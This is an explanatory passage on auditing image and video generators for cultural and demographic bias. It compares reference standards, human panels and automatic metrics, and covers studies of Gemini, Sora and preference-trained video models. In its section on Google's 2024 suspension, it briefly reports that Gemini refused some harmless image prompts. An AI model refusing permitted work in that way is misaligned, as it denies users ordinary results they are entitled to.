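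A name can also suggest more than one trait. A Hausa name usually suggests a Muslim from northern Nigeria and an Igbo name a Christian from the southeast, so a difference between the pictures generated for them could reflect ethnicity, religion or region. Because many Yoruba are Muslim and many are Christian, an auditor can compare the pictures for two Yoruba names that differ mainly in religion. If those pictures differ as much as the Hausa and Igbo ones, religion is the more likely explanation.

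## What should the images be compared with in each country?

If 38 of a generator's 100 pictures of "a doctor" show women, that share could be too low, too high or about right, depending on the reference distribution. An auditor who works across countries has four main choices of reference: equal shares, each country's own statistics, world statistics, and the shares that the people shown or the users consider fair.

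All four involve a value judgment. Smith and colleagues found that automated audits often aim for equal shares without a good justification. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) presents a way to steer generators towards a chosen mix of skin tones. It makes the target explicit so that other people can inspect it and disagree, and does not claim that any mix is correct.

### The case for and against each standard

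Friedrich and colleagues chose equal shares as the standard for their nine-language test, so every outcome should be equally likely whatever the population or training data looks like. The main advantage of this standard is that it doesn't carry existing discrimination into the images. Smith and colleagues cite user studies in which images changed people's beliefs about how common a group is in reality, so images that repeat a skew may help preserve it.

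An equal split is a less suitable target for race than for two genders, because each group's share depends on how many groups the auditor lists. With Brazil's five census categories, each group would need 20% of the pictures. Asian Brazilians, who make up 0.4% of the population, would appear at 50 times their actual share. Merging two of the categories would raise the target for each group to 25%.

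National statistics avoid that problem. *FairT2I* (2025), a method for adjusting who appears in generated images, offers employment figures as one possible target because generators tend to exaggerate real imbalances. Matching the workforce would at least stop the exaggeration, and anyone can check the figures. But *FairT2I* also points out that unequal access to education and jobs helped produce those figures. In 2018, for example, an investigation found that Tokyo Medical University had been lowering women's entrance exam scores. An audit based on Japan's statistics would treat the results of such discrimination as the correct mix.

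World statistics suit a generator with users everywhere, since there is no particular reason to judge its images of "a doctor" by any one country. *Measuring the composition and availability of human resources for health by sex* (2026), which covers 204 countries and territories, estimates that women were 43.9% of the world's doctors in 2023. The share was over 70% in Russia but 20% to 30% in countries such as Japan, Pakistan and Chad.

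A world average reflects inequalities between regions, though. Sub-Saharan Africa has 2.9 doctors per 10,000 people, compared with 36.5 in high-income countries. The region has about 15% of the world's people but only about 2% of its doctors, so a generator that matched the world's medical workforce would rarely show a doctor working there.

The people shown in the pictures, or the people who use them, can also set the standard. They experience the effects and notice problems that statistics don't cover. In workshops run by Kiden and colleagues, participants asked Gemini for pictures of children engaging with technology. The general prompt produced a museum-like scene, while African children tended to appear in schools. One participant from South Africa thought a picture set in a Congolese village reflected daily life in rural Africa. Another, from the UK, objected to how regimented the children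 looked and compared such pictures with the images aid organizations used to distribute.

That disagreement is the main difficulty with asking people, because the auditor has to decide whose opinion counts. The answers also depend on what people are asked. *BAFIS* had users vote on which of two models was less biased, judging the mix of people in the images against society's expectations. A user who expects doctors to be men could therefore rate an all-male set of images as fair. The users' rankings only partly agreed with the automatic scores.

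Auditors can also check whether a generator draws every group equally well, which Smith and colleagues call performance parity. This check needs no reference shares. If a generator often produced a nurse for "a female doctor in Japan" but never for "a male doctor in Japan", it would be at fault under all four standards.

### Scoring 100 pictures of doctors

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, publishes the share of women among doctors in each member country. *Health at a Glance 2025* (2025) reports that women made up over 70% of doctors in Latvia and around 25% in Japan in 2023. The table compares the invented set of 38 women and 62 men with each standard, using 70% for Latvia. The panel is also invented.

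| Standard | Expected share of women | Difference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | −12 points | Too few women |
| Latvia's statistics | 70% | −32 points | Far too few women |
| Japan's statistics | 25% | +13 points | Too many women |
| World statistics | 43.9% | −6 points | No clear difference |
| A panel of users in Japan | 40% | −2 points | No clear difference |

With 100 pictures, the margin of error is about 9.5 percentage points, so chance could explain the last two differences but not the first three. The same pictures show too few women for Latvia but too many for Japan by Japan's official figures. According to the panel, the number of women is about right for Japan.

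MAD would not show this reversal because it ignores direction. The deviation is 0.12 from equal shares and 0.13 from Japan's statistics. The choice of standard can also change which of two generators seems better. A generator that drew 65% women would be closer than the first to Latvia's figure (5 points away instead of 32) but further from Japan's (40 points instead of 13).

The official figures aren't exact either. The world estimate has an uncertainty range of 34.5% to 53.2%, so it is consistent with both 38% and 50%. An auditor who used the OECD average of just over half would have a different "international" standard. The figures also go out of date, because the share of doctors who are women has risen in nearly all OECD countries over the past decade. A few countries count all licensed doctors, including those who have stopped working.

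*BAFIS* reached different verdicts with different baselines. Measured against equal shares, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium had a MAD of 0.381, about twice what chance would produce with four images per prompt. But *BAFIS* found no excess bias when it compared the five models with German employment figures from February 2024. In technical and engineering jobs, every model except Playground v2.5 drew a smaller share of men than the real workforce has. Earlier comparisons with US statistics had found that models exaggerated real imbalances.

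The German result doesn't prove that the newer models are fairer. The researchers had to match 151 occupations to a few broad sectors, and a sector can have the right average while the jobs within it are badly skewed. Their German prompts also included feminine job titles, which increase the share of women in the images.

The way an auditor uses a statistic matters too. Naik and Nushi compared the share of women in pictures of various occupations with US labor figures. They found correlations of 0.84 for DALL-E 2 and 0.87 for Stable Diffusion, but the share in the pictures was close to the actual share in only a few occupations. The correlation shows that the models drew more women in jobs where more women work, but it stays high even if a model exaggerates every difference. A good match on gender also doesn't show how well a model represents race, and DALL-E 2 drew no Black people in 72%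 of the occupations.

### What "a doctor" should show when the prompt names no place

Before using Latvia's or Japan's figures, an auditor must decide which country the picture should show, and the prompt "a doctor" doesn't specify one. A generator could infer a country from the language of the prompt, produce a worldwide mix or ask the user.

Holtermann and colleagues, who measured how often a prompt's language outweighs its meaning, argue that language should affect the image for some prompts but not others. "House of the president" depends on which president the user has in mind, so a Korean prompt may reasonably produce a Korean building. "A medieval knight" should look the same in every language. They recommend that generators adapt to the type of prompt. "A doctor" falls in between, because every country has doctors but their clinics, clothing and demographics differ.

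Someone who writes in Korean probably wants a doctor who would look at home in a Korean hospital, and a default based on language means they don't have to specify that. But many languages are spoken in more than one country, so a French prompt could come from France or Chad. Language is also a poor guide to what people within a country look like. In *BAFIS*, switching from English to German prompts raised the share of white faces in four of the five models. In Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, it rose from 68% to 97%, leaving about 3% for Black, Asian and Indian faces combined. Germany's census doesn't record race, so there is no official figure to compare these shares with.

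Some participants in Kiden and colleagues' study suggested using the user's location instead. This would distinguish a user in Paris from one in Chad, but it would give the generator the wrong country when a designer in Nairobi makes a poster for a client in Brazil.

With a worldwide mix, the generator wouldn't have to guess which culture the user wants. When the workshop participants asked for a "standard breakfast", they almost always got North American bacon and eggs. Most of them saw this as a problem, although some accepted that a vague prompt needs a default, as long as it isn't always Western. They proposed that generators offer pictures from several cultures for the user to choose from. That works if the service shows several pictures at once. If it shows only one, the mix appears only across thousands of users, and a clinic in Seoul might have to try many times before it got a picture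 of a doctor that suited its leaflet.

Asking "Where is this doctor?" is the most reliable way to find out, but it slows down people who don't care about the answer, and it's impractical when another program sends the prompts. Participants also wanted generators to admit when they don't know a culture, rather than, for example, draw Ethiopian injera when asked for canjeero, a Somali flatbread. An audit should record these questions and admissions separately, or it may count a careful generator as one that failed to produce a picture.

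For the prompt "a doctor", a varied set of pictures seems the best default, unless the conversation has already established the place. World statistics or equal shares make sense as the audit's standard when the prompt names no country, and national statistics make sense when it does.

### Google's suspension of images of people in 2024

A rule that adds variety can fail when the prompt already determines who should appear. In February 2024, three weeks after launching an image feature in its Gemini app, Google stopped the app from generating images of people. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) explained on Google's behalf that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users came from all over the world. Someone who asked for football players, for example, might not want them all to have the same ethnicity.

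Raghavan, a senior vice president at the time, said the tuning failed to account for prompts where the images clearly should not show a range of people, including prompts about particular historical settings. The post doesn't list the pictures that caused the complaints, but Kiden and colleagues mention racially diverse Nazi soldiers. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless prompts. Raghavan said that users who asked for "a Black teacher in a classroom" or "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get what they requested.

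The episode shows that a single reference distribution can't apply to every prompt. A set of pictures with equal shares of several ethnic groups might be a good response to "someone walking a dog" but would be historically wrong for "a German soldier in 1943". An audit that compared the images for both prompts with equal shares would have given the inaccurate soldier images a high score.

The episode with the German soldiers doesn't show that US racial categories caused the failure. Raghavan refers to ethnicity in general and gives the global audience as the reason for the rule. He doesn't say which groups Google used, or whether the tuning changed the users' prompts or the image model. A rule based on Brazil's census categories would have led to the same mistake with the soldiers. The episode also isn't an argument against varying people's appearance in pictures of "a doctor", where the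 prompt leaves it open.

Google's report on a later model, *Imagen 3* (2024), says the company still sought varied results within the requirements of the prompt. For generic prompts asking for people, it measured how often all the images for a prompt fell into a single category of perceived gender, age or skin tone. This test needs no reference distribution, but it is as easy to pass as OpenAI's similar measure of variety.

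### An accurate detail can still be a stereotype

The German soldiers were inaccurate, but an accurate picture can also be unfair. A detail is accurate if it fits the place, but it becomes a stereotype when the generator adds it far more often than it occurs in reality, or only for certain people. For example, the Sydney Opera House is in Australia, but most pictures of Australian life shouldn't include it. A detail can also be inaccurate without being a stereotype, as when a single image shows injera instead of canjeero.

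An auditor has to look at the whole set of pictures. Suppose that 30% of the women on a city street in India wear saris. If a generator puts 95% of them in saris, each picture is plausible, but the set is a stereotype. Even a generator that gets the 30% right could stereotype by showing every street vendor in a sari and every lawyer in a suit. The auditor would find this only by counting saris separately for each occupation.

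A generator could match the 25% share of women among Japan's doctors exactly and still place every woman in a children's ward and every man in an operating room. The OECD reports that women doctors do tend to work more in fields like pediatrics and less in surgery, but this generator would leave out the many female surgeons and male pediatricians.

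## Can automatic measures replace judges from the cultures shown?

Auditors can use workforce statistics to check whether a generator draws too few women as doctors in Japan, but not whether the clinic looks Japanese. People who know Japan can often tell at a glance, but asking them takes time and money, so many auditors use software instead. Software is fairly good at identifying the objects in a picture, but its scores agree only weakly with local people's judgments of whether those objects fit their culture. Local judges often disagree with one another too.

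### What South Asian participants noticed

Qadri, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *AI's Regimes of Representation*, held focus groups with 15 people from Pakistan, 13 from India and 8 from Bangladesh. The researchers drew on participants' suggestions to write 120 prompts, and ran each on two of four generators (DALL-E, Imagen, Parti and Stable Diffusion). Each participant then discussed the pictures for four or five prompts with others from the same country. The versions of the generators used in the study are now long out of date.

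Some pictures missed the subject. For "Heer Ranjha", a love story set in rural Punjab, a generator drew a man dressed like a king and left out Heer, the woman. Others replaced one South Asian culture with another. Pictures of Bangladesh's Language Day contained Hindi text, and pictures of its Liberation War showed men in turbans who reminded one participant of Indian soldiers. FairFace couldn't detect that mistake because it has no separate label for Bangladeshis. Many of the other complaints were about clichés. Peshawar appeared as a dusty street with a few rickshaws, without the markets, frescoes and old woodwork that a Pakistani participant had hoped to see.

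Participants' nationality and caste affected what they noticed. Pakistani and Bangladeshi participants objected more strongly than Indians when "South Asian" pictures looked Indian. Only participants from an oppressed caste described the stereotypes of Dalits in depth.

Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2024), in *Do Generative AI Models Output Harm while Representing Non-Western Cultures*, held five focus groups with 25 Indians between October and December 2023. The participants suggested the prompts and watched Stable Diffusion 2.1 generate four pictures for each. These are some of their observations:

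| Prompt | What participants noticed |
|---|---|
| Indian people in Western attire | Most of the women wore saris |
| Indian woman from South Bombay | The women looked poor and rural, though the area is one of India's richest |
| Indian breakfast | Foods from several regions shared one plate |
| Indian dance | The poses came from Odissi, an eastern dance, but the head ornaments were in the wrong place |

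Counting the women in these pictures would reveal none of the problems. Ghosh and colleagues call the first two examples exoticism, or overusing certain features of a culture, often at the expense of accuracy. They call the last two cultural misappropriation, or placing details from one culture or region in a setting where they don't belong. Participants also found it hard to avoid exoticism by rewording the prompt. When they asked for "Indian women in suits", every woman still wore a sari.

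Both studies used only four pictures per prompt, too few to show how often these faults occur. Both also concern South Asia. *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* (2025) warns that researchers who treat India as equivalent to the whole "Global South" risk erasing other populations.

### Ratings from eight countries

Kiden and colleagues covered a wider range of countries: Ireland, Kazakhstan, Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, South Korea, Switzerland and Uganda. They used the Gemini app available in 2025 to generate three pictures for each of 13 English prompts per country, 312 in all. Researchers from these countries and 16 outside evaluators then rated the pictures of their own country.

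The evaluators found stereotypes in nearly 75% of the pictures and considered about half of those demeaning. The Swiss evaluators found a stereotype in every picture but nothing demeaning in any, explaining that Switzerland promotes the same idealized image to tourists. The Ugandans found 60% of their pictures demeaning. Gemini had shown only rural, poorer settings, even for the capital, Kampala, and one evaluator feared that such pictures would put tourists off. A program that only counted stereotypes would rate the Swiss pictures as worse than the Ugandan ones.

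Numerical ratings can also miss what the raters think. The Irish group gave fairly positive emotional ratings to pictures of families, many of which showed alcohol. In discussion, they laughed at the pictures but also described them as an accumulation of small insults.

Some groups may be absent altogether. In one of the study's earlier workshops, a participant from Myanmar said he had tried almost every AI service without getting a recognizable picture of Rohingya culture. A person who knows the culture can report such a failure even when the picture looks plausible to everyone else.

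### How the automatic methods work

One automatic method starts with a list of stereotypes. The SeeGULL dataset (2023) pairs nationalities with stereotypes that language models suggested and human raters checked. Many of these, such as "attractive", are hard to identify in a picture, so Jha, Prabhakaran and colleagues selected the more visible ones, such as "sombrero", for ViSAGe (2024), which covers 135 nationalities. An auditor generates pictures for each nationality, has people or software record what they contain, and counts how often the listed items appear. The count is easy to interpret but covers only stereotypes already on the list, so it can miss patterns like the forests in pictures from Finnish prompts.

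Similarity scores don't require a list. CLIPScore usually compares the picture with its own prompt, but an auditor can use another text, such as a statement that the image is culturally relevant to Ghana. The auditor can also compare the picture with real photographs of the same object, if suitable ones exist.

A vision-language model can describe a picture or answer questions about it. In *Exposing Blindspots* (2025), software retrieves Wikipedia text about the picture's subject, a small language model turns the text into yes-or-no questions, and a vision-language model answers them from the picture. The questions give the vision-language model information it may not have learned in training, provided that Wikipedia covers the subject well.

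*CuRe* instead measures how much a generator's pictures change when the prompt contains more information. Its 300 test subjects come from 64 countries and include foods, buildings, clothes and well-known people. One is banku, a Ghanaian food that the benchmark classes as a dumpling. Recent generators responded to successively longer prompts like this:

| Prompt | Picture |
|---|---|
| An image of banku | A bank |
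| An image of banku, from Ghana | A man |
| An image of banku, a type of dumpling from Ghana | Dumplings |

If the generator had already connected the name with the food, the extra words would have made little difference. To turn this idea into a score, the researchers compare the pictures for "banku" with the same generator's pictures for "dumpling":

Name score = similarity(pictures from the name, pictures from the category)

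The score was 0.83 for pierogi, a Polish dumpling, but only 0.49 for banku. They then add the category to the prompt and measure the change:

Change = (score with the category added) − (score with the name alone)

If adding "a type of dumpling" raised banku's score from 0.49 to 0.80, the change would be 0.31, suggesting that the generator had not learned what the name meant. (The published version adds a constant of 0.5, which doesn't affect the ranking.)

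This method avoids the expense of collecting real photographs. But the comparison pictures come from the generator being tested, so nothing in the calculation represents real banku. A generator that drew the same generic dumpling for both prompts would get an excellent score. According to *CuRe*, a Ghanaian viewer would see just such a dumpling in the last picture in the table. The score can therefore show that a generator doesn't recognize a name, but not that it gets the details wrong.

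### How closely the scores match people's ratings

To check its measures, *CuRe* hired three online workers for each subject and generator, all with the nationality of the subject's country. They rated pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-dev on scales from 1 to 5. The next table shows how closely the rankings from five automatic measures matched the workers' rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Each range covers the three generators.

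| Automatic measure | Could you find this in your country? | Is this the named object? | Does it resemble real photographs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to real photographs | 0.25 to 0.27 | 0.33 to 0.39 | 0.44 to 0.51 |
| Similarity to the object's name | 0.18 to 0.24 | 0.31 to 0.35 | 0.35 to 0.44 |
| Similarity to a statement of cultural relevance | 0.05 to 0.13 | −0.02 to 0.08 | −0.04 to 0.11 |
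| *CuRe*'s combined text score | 0.23 to 0.27 | 0.34 to 0.38 | 0.39 to 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.17 to 0.27 | 0.37 to 0.41 | 0.39 to 0.40 |

Four of the five measures did worst on the question about the rater's country, where the best reached only 0.27. They did better on visual resemblance, which requires little cultural knowledge. The fifth, similarity to a statement of cultural relevance, barely worked on any of the three questions.

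The combined text score averages two similarities, one to the object's name and one to a text giving its category and country. *CuRe* reports much stronger correlations than earlier methods, and this holds for the cultural-relevance statement. On the first question, however, the combined score improved on the object's name alone by only 0.02 to 0.05. The score based on change did slightly worse than the combined score for the two newer generators, with correlations of about 0.2 in the expected direction. It hardly worked for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

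Noise in the human ratings lowers all of these figures. If half of the variation in the workers' average ratings were noise, even a perfect measure would reach a correlation of only about 0.7. The first question was also ambiguous, because it asked whether the item in the picture could be found in the worker's country. For "Hardangerbunad", a Norwegian costume, a generator drew a fjord. One Norwegian rated it 1 out of 5 because it wasn't a costume, while another rated it 5 because the landscape was typically Norwegian. Both ratings are reasonable, but no automatic measure could match both.

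*Exposing Blindspots* tested CLIPScore on edited pictures. The study instructed five open image editors, including FLUX.1 Kontext and Qwen-Image-Edit, to make a picture represent a subject such as a modern house in Kenya, then repeated the instruction until they had made five edits. The 17 raters judged only pictures of their own country. Three came from each of China, Kenya, South Korea, Nigeria and the United States, and two came from India.

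Over the five edits, the average CLIPScore rose by 0.7% while the human score fell by more than 40%. An auditor who relied on CLIPScore would have concluded that the pictures were stable. However, the human score averages ratings of cultural representation and image quality, and it correlated more strongly with an automatic measure of how attractive a picture looks (0.78) than with CLIPScore (0.42). Much of the fall may therefore reflect visible damage from repeated editing rather than cultural mistakes.

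The study's own question-based measure looked better. People and software reportedly agreed on the best of four versions of a picture 73.8% of the time and on the worst 83.7% of the time. But agreement averages only about 48% and 67% in the study's breakdown by model and country, which covers choices of the unedited picture as best and the fifth edit as worst. In Kenya, agreement on the best picture was below 35% for four of the five models. A judge could also do well on this test just by noticing which pictures had deteriorated.

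CulturalFrames (Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) examines whether pictures meet both the stated and the unstated expectations of a culture. It also found that existing automatic scores correlated poorly with people's judgments. Unstated expectations are particularly hard to measure with CLIPScore, since a prompt for a wedding doesn't list the customs a local viewer expects to see.

CLIPScore does better on simple choices, as in *SoS*, where it only compared how well a picture matched each of two cultures. Judging whether a picture looks more Finnish or more German is easier than judging whether a Finnish costume is correct.

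### When the judge and the generator share the same gaps

An automatic judge learns from pictures and text, much of it from the same web pages that the generator learned from. If those pages contain few pictures of banku, the generator may draw it wrongly and the judge may miss the error. If most of their pictures of Indian women show saris, both may treat the sari as normal, and agreement between them is then weak evidence that the generator represents India accurately.

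*CuRe* calls this problem "generative entanglement" and suggests that it may have distorted some of the paper's own results. The Stable Diffusion models scored especially well for matching text when the scoring model was a version of CLIP trained on LAION-2B, a web dataset that also supplied their training data. Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 0.240 and the newer FLUX.1-dev 0.218, although people rated the two about equally. A scoring model with different training data also rated the older model higher, but by a smaller margin, so shared data may explain part of the gap but not all of it.

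The same uncertainty affects comparisons between countries. *Exposing Blindspots* used CLIP to group the generated pictures and found that those for Kenya and Nigeria were very similar, as were those for China and South Korea. The generators may have blurred the differences between these countries, but CLIP may also be poor at distinguishing them. Kenyan and Nigerian raters could settle the question for their countries by sorting a mixed set of the pictures by country.

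Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much larger judge, also made errors. It tended to overlook culturally specific details and sometimes invented them, as with Ghanaian jollof rice. It also mistook details of Chuseok, a Korean festival, for Chinese ones. Such errors were more common for countries in the Global South, although they also occurred with Sami headwear from Finland. Gemini 2.0 Flash is now several generations old, and newer models are probably more accurate on these subjects. A new comparison with local raters is needed to test whether they are accurate enough.

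A flawed automatic judge can still make a fair comparison if its flaws affect both sides equally. When Urman and colleagues compared pictures from original and revised prompts, the same model described both sets, so its general tendencies can't easily explain why Union Jacks became more common. Such comparisons work best when the country stays the same and only the prompt or generator changes.

An automatic judge works less well for comparing countries. Suppose 40% of a generator's pictures of Italy and 40% of its pictures of Ghana contain a cultural mistake, and the judge detects 90% of the Italian mistakes but only half of the Ghanaian ones. It would report mistakes in 36% of the Italian pictures and 20% of the Ghanaian ones. The generator would seem much better at drawing Ghana only because the judge missed more of the mistakes there.

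Auditors can correct this by having people check a sample by hand. If Ghanaian raters find that the software detects half of the mistakes and raises no false alarms, the auditor can divide the reported 20% by 0.5 to get the true 40%. The sample has to be random, because people who check only the pictures the software flagged will find its false alarms but none of the mistakes it missed.

Auditors can also give the judge real photographs for comparison, or use several judges with different training data. Either helps only if the photographs or training data cover the culture well. Free-form descriptions, which revealed the Finnish forests, avoid the limits of a fixed list but still depend on the software naming things correctly. Auditors won't learn that a dancer has the wrong ornament if every description says only "jewelry".

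### Problems with human panels

People from the culture are also an imperfect standard. In the study by Kiden and colleagues, agreement among each country's raters averaged 0.53 for Pakistan but only 0.01 for South Korea and −0.06 for Nigeria, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. With about three raters per country, one person can change the result completely.

Ratings can be useful even when agreement is low, because one rater may notice a mistake that the others miss. When Gemini depicted a Swiss person in lederhosen, the two French-speaking raters gave the picture 5 and 4 out of 5 for coherence, but the only German speaker, who recognized the outfit as Bavarian, gave it 1. A majority vote would have recorded the picture as an accurate depiction of Switzerland, so an auditor should ask why a lone rater disagrees before averaging the scores.

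High agreement can be equally misleading. The Irish and Pakistani groups agreed more than most, but the members of each were all women of similar age. In the Nigerian group, a woman found one picture of a Nigerian person demeaning and two men did not. She was also the only one of the three who still lived in Nigeria, so the difference could reflect gender, residence or personal opinion. A study would need many more people to separate these explanations.

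Living abroad can make people more or less sensitive to a mistake. Irish participants abroad reacted more strongly to pictures of people drinking Guinness than those in Ireland did, because the pictures reminded them of remarks they had heard from foreigners. Qadri and colleagues deliberately included members of the South Asian diaspora, and several participants described having to correct stereotypes when they traveled. Their experience is relevant to how outsiders may use the pictures. But someone who left Lagos 20 years ago may be a poor judge of what people wear there now. Panels should record where each rater lives and how long they have lived there.

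Recruitment also excludes people. Qadri and colleagues' study, Kiden and colleagues' workshops and *CuRe*'s survey were all in English. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that their participants, almost half of them academic researchers, may mostly represent the urban upper classes. *CuRe*'s workers all had access to an online work platform, and 92% had used generative AI at least a few times. Someone who speaks only Hausa or Quechua could not have taken part in any of these studies, although an audit of prompts in those languages would need such people.

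Judges' pay affects who can take part and whether they are treated fairly. Qadri and colleagues paid each participant the local equivalent of $300 for two 90-minute sessions and a survey, or about $10,800 for all 36. *CuRe* paid the platform's minimum of $8 an hour. At ten minutes each, its 2,700 surveys would cost about $3,600 before fees, which many research teams could afford. Unpaid panels cost less, but they favor people with spare time, and they rely on communities that a product serves badly to improve it for free. Participants in Kiden and colleagues' workshops worried about companies extracting cultural knowledge in this way. They wanted communities to keep control of their data and companies to hire cultural experts onto their teams.

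Collecting more human votes doesn't help if the voters aren't from the cultures shown. Public votes on a popular comparison site imply that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large would beat version 1.5 about 93% of the time. When *CuRe* asked workers from the countries concerned how well the pictures represented their culture, the newer model scored only about 0.3 points higher on a five-point scale. The site's voters were probably responding mainly to how good the pictures looked.

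### Choosing a judge for each task

Software is suitable for counting things with a clear name and appearance, such as saris, snow or flags, across thousands of pictures. It can also compare a picture with real photographs about as consistently as people do. When *CuRe*'s workers ranked four photographs by their similarity to a generated picture, two workers agreed on the order of about 77% of the pairs, while software and a worker agreed on about 75%. Maurya and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini judged skin tone more accurately than untrained people in Munich. These tasks all depend on what is visible, and an auditor can check the results with a modest random sample.

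Local judges are necessary when the answer depends on knowledge that the picture and prompt don't supply, such as which region a sari comes from or whether a festival scene belongs to the right country. The panel must include people with the knowledge each question requires. A Swiss panel without German speakers might approve an image with lederhosen, and a panel of Indians may not notice that a Bangladeshi scene looks Indian.

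Only people can decide whether a picture is demeaning, because that depends on its effect on them. Software trained on past ratings could predict their answer, but Swiss and Ugandan evaluators reacted so differently to stereotypes that a prediction learned from one group could easily be wrong for the other. An auditor may learn more about this from a short discussion with 20 people than from automatic scores for 20,000 pictures, as long as the auditor doesn't present their opinions as those of a whole country.

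## How are video generators audited across cultures?

Auditors can check who appears in a video, and in what setting, from single frames. But a video also contains things that no single frame shows. A greeting is a sequence of movements, and when two people interact, one may lead and the other follow. A person's apparent ethnicity can change during a clip. Some newer generators also produce sound, so the people shown have voices and accents. Auditors have begun to measure movement and changes over time, but they have measured sound very little and accent apparently not at all.

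Early audits of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, covered the same questions as image audits. *Gender Bias in Text-to-Video Generation Models* (Nadeem, Sohail and colleagues, 2025) is an academic case study of Sora. The magazine WIRED tested Sora with 250 prompts the same year. According to the AI Incident Database, a public record of problems with AI systems, WIRED found that Sora tended to show professors and CEOs as men and flight attendants and childcare workers as women, and that its portrayals of disabled people were limited or stereotyped.

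### Associations in Sora's videos

In a larger study of Sora, *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026), Sun, Saxon and colleagues looked for associations that viewers might not notice in any one video. Their Video Embedding Association Test (VEAT) adapts a psychological test that measures how quickly people pair groups with pleasant or unpleasant words, but it compares videos instead.

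Sora had no public programming interface at the time, so the researchers entered the prompts by hand and downloaded 3,660 five-second videos. Most prompts about people asked for "the face of" someone on a gray background. Other prompts were pleasant words, such as "love" and "peace", or unpleasant ones, such as "murder" and "filth". The researchers used CLIP to turn 20 frames from each video into lists of numbers, and averaged the lists for each video. They calculated each video's lean, meaning its average similarity to the pleasant videos minus its average similarity to the unpleasant ones.

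The effect size d compares the leans of two groups:

d = (average lean of group 1 − average lean of group 2) / standard deviation of all the leans

If the average leans are 0.030 and 0.010 and the standard deviation is 0.018, d is (0.030 − 0.010) / 0.018 = 1.1, so the gap between the groups is slightly larger than the typical variation among the videos. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

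| More associated with pleasantness | Less associated | d |
|---|---|---|
| European Americans | African Americans | 1.13 |
| Women | Men | 1.07 |
| European American men | African American men | 1.41 |
| European American women | European American men | 1.15 |
| African American women | European American men | 1.35 |
| African American women | European American women | 0.24 (not significant) |

If the leans follow a bell curve, a d of 1.13 means that a random video of a European American leans further towards pleasantness than a random video of an African American about 83% of the time. The lower rows show that the racial gap is mainly among men.

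These associations may come partly from CLIP rather than Sora. Videos of "death" and "murder" may also be darker than videos of "love", which could explain some of the racial difference. The method correctly rated flowers as more pleasant than insects in the study's basic checks, but that doesn't rule out either problem.

Sun and colleagues also measured how strongly Sora associated 17 occupations with each race and gender, and compared the results with 2024 figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The correlation was 0.93 with the percentage of men in each occupation and 0.83 with the percentage of white people. They conclude that Sora's bias largely reflects real disparities.

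Human ratings from the same study suggest that Sora also exaggerates gender imbalances in occupations. Raters perceived men in more than 27 of the 30 videos for each of three occupations, including doctor, but only 63% of US doctors are men. VEAT scores showed a small to medium male association for these occupations, apparently because work clothes influenced the similarity scores. The method can therefore rank occupations by their association with men without showing how few women appear, so auditors should also count the men and women in the videos.

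The study then added instructions against bias to the prompts. These shifted every occupation and award towards women and Black people, whatever the original association. Effect sizes moved towards zero for occupations associated with men or white people, but videos of janitors and postal workers went from a slight association with European Americans to one with African Americans. The Nobel Peace Prize, already slightly associated with women at −0.10, moved to −0.23 and −0.26 with two versions of the instruction. Like the German gender star, the instructions always pushed in one direction, so they couldn't balance occupations with opposite skews.

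VEAT's formula would work with any pair of groups, but this study compared American groups and used American occupational statistics as benchmarks. The names it used, such as Emily and Lashandra, signal race mainly to people familiar with American naming customs. The comparison doesn't include Asian, Latino or Indigenous people. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is limited to English prompts and Western contexts.

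### Training on human preferences

Developers often give a video model extra training to make its output more appealing. They collect pairs of images, ask people which they prefer, and train a reward model to predict the answers. The video model then learns to produce frames that the reward model scores highly. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) tested how this training affects the people shown in the videos.

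VideoBiasEval's prompts describe events instead of occupations. Each prompt combines a person, one of 42 verbs and a setting, as in "a person is baking cookies in a cozy kitchen". Another set of prompts adds one of FairFace's seven ethnic labels, which the study also links to US census conventions. Three vision-language models labeled 16 frames from each video, and the framework combined their labels by voting. The only gender labels were man and woman.

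In a controlled experiment, the researchers trained one open video model with three reward models. The table shows their scores converted to percentages. The share of men comes from prompts that named an ethnicity, and the share of white people comes from prompts that did not.

| Video model | Men | White people | Same gender label in every frame | Same ethnic label in every frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
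| Before extra training | 90% | 89% | 88.5% | 56.7% |
| Trained with HPSv2.0 | 96% | 87% | 98.3% | 70.5% |
| Trained with HPSv2.1 | 61% | 93% | 94.4% | 83.3% |
| Trained with PickScore | 69% | 88% | 94.1% | 75.6% |

Cai and colleagues conclude that preference training strengthens bias and makes it steadier over time. The table supports the claim about steadiness for all three reward models, but the effect on gender depends on the reward model. HPSv2.0 increased the share of men, while the other two reduced it substantially. In two existing pairs of models, the versions trained on preferences showed slightly more men (76% instead of 74%, and 92% instead of 88%).

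The percentages for white people required a correction because the study's ethnicity scores don't match its definition. It defines the score as a group's share minus one-seventh, so no score should be below −0.14, but its tables contain scores as low as −0.43. These scores would be consistent with a calculation that counted only the groups that appeared at least once. If so, white people's share rose from 89% to 93% with HPSv2.1, and their published score fell from 0.64 to 0.43, an apparent improvement, because fewer other groups appeared at all.

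A person's apparent ethnicity should stay the same throughout a video, so a consistent label across frames isn't a fault in itself. The concern is that a consistent, polished stereotype looks more believable than one with visible glitches. The classifier can also cause labels to change between frames. For example, a Brazilian who would identify as brown might be labeled White in one frame and Latino in the next without any change in appearance.

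The preferences came from two image collections, HPDv2 and Pick-a-Pic. Between images of a man and a woman doing the same action, HPDv2's raters preferred men for 18 of 26 actions, and Pick-a-Pic's preferred women for 11 of 18. The study suggests that raters favored Western-centric aesthetics, but this is hard to assess because its main text doesn't give their nationalities. White people accounted for just over 40% of the preferred images in both collections, but this could happen without any preference if they appeared more often in the pairs. The training data for HPSv2.1 is unpublished.

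To test whether the preferences could be controlled, the researchers trained a reward model on data that always favored women. The resulting video model still showed about 65% men. All of these video models are now several generations old.

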